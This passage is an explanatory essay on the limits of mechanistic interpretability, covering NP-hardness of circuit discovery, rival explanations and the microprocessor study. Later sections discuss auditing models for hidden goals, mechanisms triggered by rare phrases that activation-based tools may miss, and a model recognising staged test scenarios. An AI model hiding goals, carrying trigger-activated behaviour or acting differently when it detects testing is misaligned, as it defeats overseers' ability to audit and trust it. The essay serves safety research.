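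People can only check and use a circuit if it is small. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked how hard it is to find small circuits. The simplest version of the problem starts with a network of ReLU neurons, one input and a size limit, and the task is to decide whether any set of neurons within that limit gives the same output on that input as the whole network.

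Testing every set of neurons in a network quickly becomes infeasible. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets, so one with 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more neurons in the same time.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which makes it doubtful that a cleverer method could avoid most of this work. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this has not been proved.

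For one of their proofs, the researchers started from a known hard problem, which is to decide whether a crowd contains k people who all know each other. They showed how to build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The weights are such that the network has a sufficient circuit of

k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons exactly when such a group exists. With 100 people, 1,000 acquainted pairs and k = 10, the network has 1,102 neurons and the circuit has 57. Anyone with a fast way to find small circuits in every network could therefore find such groups fast too, although there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten.

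*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) later extended the analysis to other questions that researchers ask.

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast method exists |
| A sufficient circuit for one input, of any size, and one neuron it cannot lose | Fast method exists |
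| A sufficient circuit for one input, within a size limit | NP-hard |
| A set of neurons, within a size limit, that transfers one input's output to others when patched | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit for every possible input, within a size limit | Probably harder still |

Checking a circuit for one input takes a single run. A circuit meant to work for every input might need a separate check for each, so that problem is probably harder. Keeping the network shallow does not remove the difficulty.

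Accepting an approximate answer helps only to a limited extent. If the usual conjectures hold, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. A fast method also cannot be right in all but a very small number of cases. But the 2024 theorems do not exclude a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

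These are also worst-case results, meaning that no fast method works on every network, including those built to encode puzzles about acquaintances. Training might produce networks that are easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. They also note that researchers could translate the one-input problem into satisfiability, a standard problem in logic. Satisfiability is NP-hard too, but programs that solve it work reasonably well in practice.

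The second row of the table shows that a more modest question can be much easier to answer. One can delete neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about 1,000 runs. The remaining circuit is sufficient and contains one neuron that it certainly needs, though it may contain many others that it doesn't. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC, which also deletes components step by step, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding such circuits.

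Hardness therefore limits what researchers can guarantee more than what they can find. Researchers learned a lot about GPT-2 small from the 26 heads in the "Mary" and "John" circuit, although 13 heads did nearly as well. The more worrying problem is that a circuit that works on every input is much harder to find than one that works on a few. A circuit can pass every test on a chosen set of texts and still fail on others, and practical search methods do not prevent this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses how to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

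### Several explanations of one network

Even someone who could list every circuit might not know which one explains the network. For example, a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It adds up the contributions of four neurons and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| Contribution | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
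| P = ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q = ReLU(b − a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R = ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S = −2 × ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The four neurons can form 16 circuits, including the empty one, and six of these give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six fail if any neuron is removed. One consists of P and Q, which each detect one input without the other, and the other consists of R and S, which count the inputs and cancel the count if it reaches two. Both circuits are perfectly accurate and the same size, but they use different algorithms and share no neurons.

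Further deletions help decide between them. If P and Q were the whole explanation, deleting S would change nothing, but deleting it makes the network output "yes" when both inputs are 1. If R and S were the whole explanation, deleting R would break the network, but P and Q keep it working. The only account that fits all 16 cases is that both mechanisms run at once. A researcher who stopped after finding the first accurate circuit would have missed this, and in a large network nobody can try every deletion.

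A single circuit can also have several descriptions. On these four inputs, "the inputs differ" and "the sum is odd" are either both true or both false. Only new inputs, such as a = 2 and b = 0, can make one true and the other false. For those values, P and Q alone would output "yes", which fits the first description, while R and S alone would output "no", which fits the second.

One reply is that an explanation should do more than produce the right output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require each step of an explanation to match the network's activations at the corresponding layer. This would rule out many rival explanations, including any algorithm that gives the right answers but computes them in a different order from the network.

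More resources would not produce one best explanation for every purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends partly on which concepts the reader already has and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a simpler explanation than someone who needs a guarantee. Having several explanations that fit therefore does not matter much if they agree about the cases the reader cares about. It is a serious problem for safety when explanations agree on every test but disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Two groups that studied the same small networks for reordering objects had trouble even with every possible input available.

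### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of text

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that an explanation of a large model cannot be both detailed and short. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller than the weights. They suggest that if such a short text captured what the model does, one could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

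The modular addition network fits this reasoning. It has a short explanation, and a few lines of code could replace its 227,000 parameters.

Something can be long without being hard to understand. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory with a million entries to a paragraph, but one sentence can explain how to use it. If many of a language model's weights store facts in a similar way, people could understand how the model looks up a capital city without reading every capital it stores.

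People also rarely need a whole explanation at once. Programmers understand large programs in layers, and look at the details of one part only when they have a question about it. If a billion pages described a model, and every page of summary led to ten more detailed pages, a reader could get from the top page to any of the billion in nine steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest something similar when they consider whether people could understand very capable AI given enough time, concise explanations, and tools to extend their memory.

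This only works if the summaries send the reader to the right page. If each choice is right 95 per cent of the time, all nine will be right only 63 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main objection is that summaries leave out exceptions. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the cases where something goes wrong. A reader can look up how the model handles Texas, but wouldn't know which page to open to find out whether it ever does anything dangerous.

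Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. Linear probes and steering directions already work this way. They can answer particular questions without a complete explanation of the model, so the argument that such an explanation would be too long does not count against them.

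### Systems that someone has to run

Some critics doubt that even a complete explanation would let anyone predict what an advanced AI system will do. They appeal to computational irreducibility, which means that no shortcut gives the result of a process faster than running it. Adding up the numbers from 1 to n is reducible, because n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer at once. But nobody knows such a formula for the procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 27, the procedure takes 111 steps to reach 1, and the only known way to find that count is to go through the steps.

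The critics compare an AI system in the real world to an ecosystem, where biologists often can't tell what an invasive species will do until it arrives. They think the most efficient way to find out how an AI would behave is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, and that studying its circuits first would not save any work.

Predicting a large network's exact outputs is probably no easier than running it. Nobody can list a strong chess program's moves in advance without doing about as much calculation as the program. But someone who knows roughly how it searches for moves and evaluates positions can predict that it will beat an amateur. People similarly predict a good deal about each other from goals and habits. Safety testers mostly need coarse predictions like these, because whether a model will hide a mistake matters much more to them than the exact words it uses.

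Irreducibility is also a matter of degree. Chemists can predict a lot with simplified models, while ecologists can predict much less, and nobody can say in advance whether the study of neural networks will be more like chemistry or ecology.

Running a model is also a poor substitute for inspecting its internals when the concern is harm. The test has to give the model a real chance to do damage, or an imitation that the model cannot tell from a real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when a test scenario was staged. Even incomplete information about a model's intentions is valuable if testers can get it before the model acts.

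The critics have a stronger case about the environment. Anyone who makes a prediction from a model's internals assumes that laboratory findings will still hold in new conditions, and the weights contain no information about what those conditions will be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a related limit. Mechanistic interpretability explains models, but people use systems, which may add tools, repeated attempts or several models working together. A group of agents, like a market of traders, can behave in ways that nobody would discover by studying one member. Researchers would have to study the whole system to discover such behavior, however much they worked on each model's weights.

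### Full access to a microprocessor

Unlike biologists, researchers who study neural networks can record and change everything in the system they study. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much such access helps. They used neuroscientists' methods to analyse a simulation of the Atari 2600's microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand at every level. Many of the methods, when used naively, did not lead to a meaningful understanding of the chip.

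Ablation can accurately show what breaks when a part is removed without showing what the part does. Suppose a researcher removes a single transistor and "Donkey Kong" stops working while another game still runs. The researcher might conclude that the transistor is specific to "Donkey Kong", when it might do one small step of arithmetic that the other game happens not to need. Ablating an attention head or a neuron can mislead researchers in the same way.

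Adolfi and colleagues make a similar point in their 2024 paper, with proofs that apply even to networks whose every weight is known. This counters the common assumption that artificial networks are easy to study because every part is open to inspection. Access makes each experiment easy but does not reduce the number of possible circuits.

Engineers designed the chip and can explain it, so the study shows a weakness in the methods, not a limit on what people can know. They understand a chip as a hierarchy, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form larger modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether such a hierarchy can summarise the brain. The same question is open for large neural networks, and if they have no comparable modules, better methods will not find any.

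Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems where the right answer is known. Interpretability researchers have begun to do this, for instance with the benchmark network that contains a known circuit.

### Finding nothing

An auditor can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism by finding one, but showing that it contains none requires ruling out every place where one could be. Pafla and colleagues write that many methods for explaining AI reveal defects "without guaranteeing their absence".

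In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception in AI models, because the tools leave too much of a model unexplained to rule it out. He still considers interpretability useful as one safeguard among several.

How strong the evidence from a clean audit is depends on how often the audit finds a problem when one exists. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm.

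| Hidden goals that the audit finds | Models that pass | Of these, models with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 985 | 85 (8.6%) |
| 80% | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| 99% | 901 | 1 (0.1%) |

The first row uses the highest success rate that auditors without training data achieved in the 2026 auditing game. At that rate, a clean result lowers the risk only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. The other rows show that better methods would lower it substantially more. But auditors have to estimate their success rate mostly from planted goals, and if goals that nobody planted are harder to find, a clean result lowers the risk by less than the table shows.

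Rare triggers make the problem harder. Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens all depend on activations, so they may be unable to detect a mechanism triggered by a particular phrase until that phrase appears in the input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token phrases, far too many to try. The mechanism's weights are always present, which is a good reason to examine the network's internals as well as its behaviour. But to rule the mechanism out, auditors would have to understand every weight that could be part of it.

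Removing a mechanism that causes harmful behavior may not stop the behavior, because the model may have other circuits that can produce it. Disabling all of them requires a set of neurons that includes at least one from every circuit sufficient for the behavior. Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding a small set of this kind is NP-hard.

A mathematical proof could in principle rule out a behaviour on every input. So far, compact proofs have worked only for tiny networks, and the verified bounds on GPT-2's feature dictionaries were too loose to be reassuring. A proof would also require a precise definition of the harmful behaviour, which is possible for "outputs the wrong sum" but much harder for "deceives the user".

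### Concepts that people cannot grasp

Everything so far assumes that people could understand a model's concepts if they found them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless some version of the principle holds. They do not argue that either form is true, and they leave defining the class to later work.

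A model may well use concepts that people do not have yet. Many of these might only need a good explanation, like the "pr" neuron, which made sense once someone translated and decoded its texts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that nobody could translate into human terms.

Some researchers hope for a theory of explanation that resembles the famous result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. One weakness of the comparison is that being able to calculate something is not enough to understand it. With enough paper and time, a person could correctly carry out every calculation in a language model by hand without learning what any of it was for.

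Experiments can hardly refute the principle. If researchers explain a puzzling neuron, its concept was not alien, but if they fail, either the concept may be alien or they may need better tools. Nobody can say which of these is true of the poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata has not yet understood.

An explanation that seems successful can also mislead. Pafla and colleagues warn that its abstractions may look like the model's own concepts when the person explaining the model supplied them. A feature labelled "formal tone" might track something quite different that usually occurs alongside formal tone in human writing. The label would then pass ordinary tests but fail on texts that have one without the other.

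If even the weak principle is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers who work on interpretability for the sake of safety should consider changing direction. They think the principle also matters beyond safety research, because AI systems may come to contain scientific knowledge that no person has. People could learn it by studying the systems if the principle is true, but otherwise they may end up depending on knowledge that none of them can understand.

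Safety depends a lot on which concepts are alien, not just how many, because a small part of a model's activations, such as the J-space in Claude, can control many of its answers.

Researchers could still make some use of a concept they did not understand. A linear probe could detect an alien concept that regularly appears before harmful actions, and researchers could then try suppressing it. But they would have to find out by trial and error what else the concept does.
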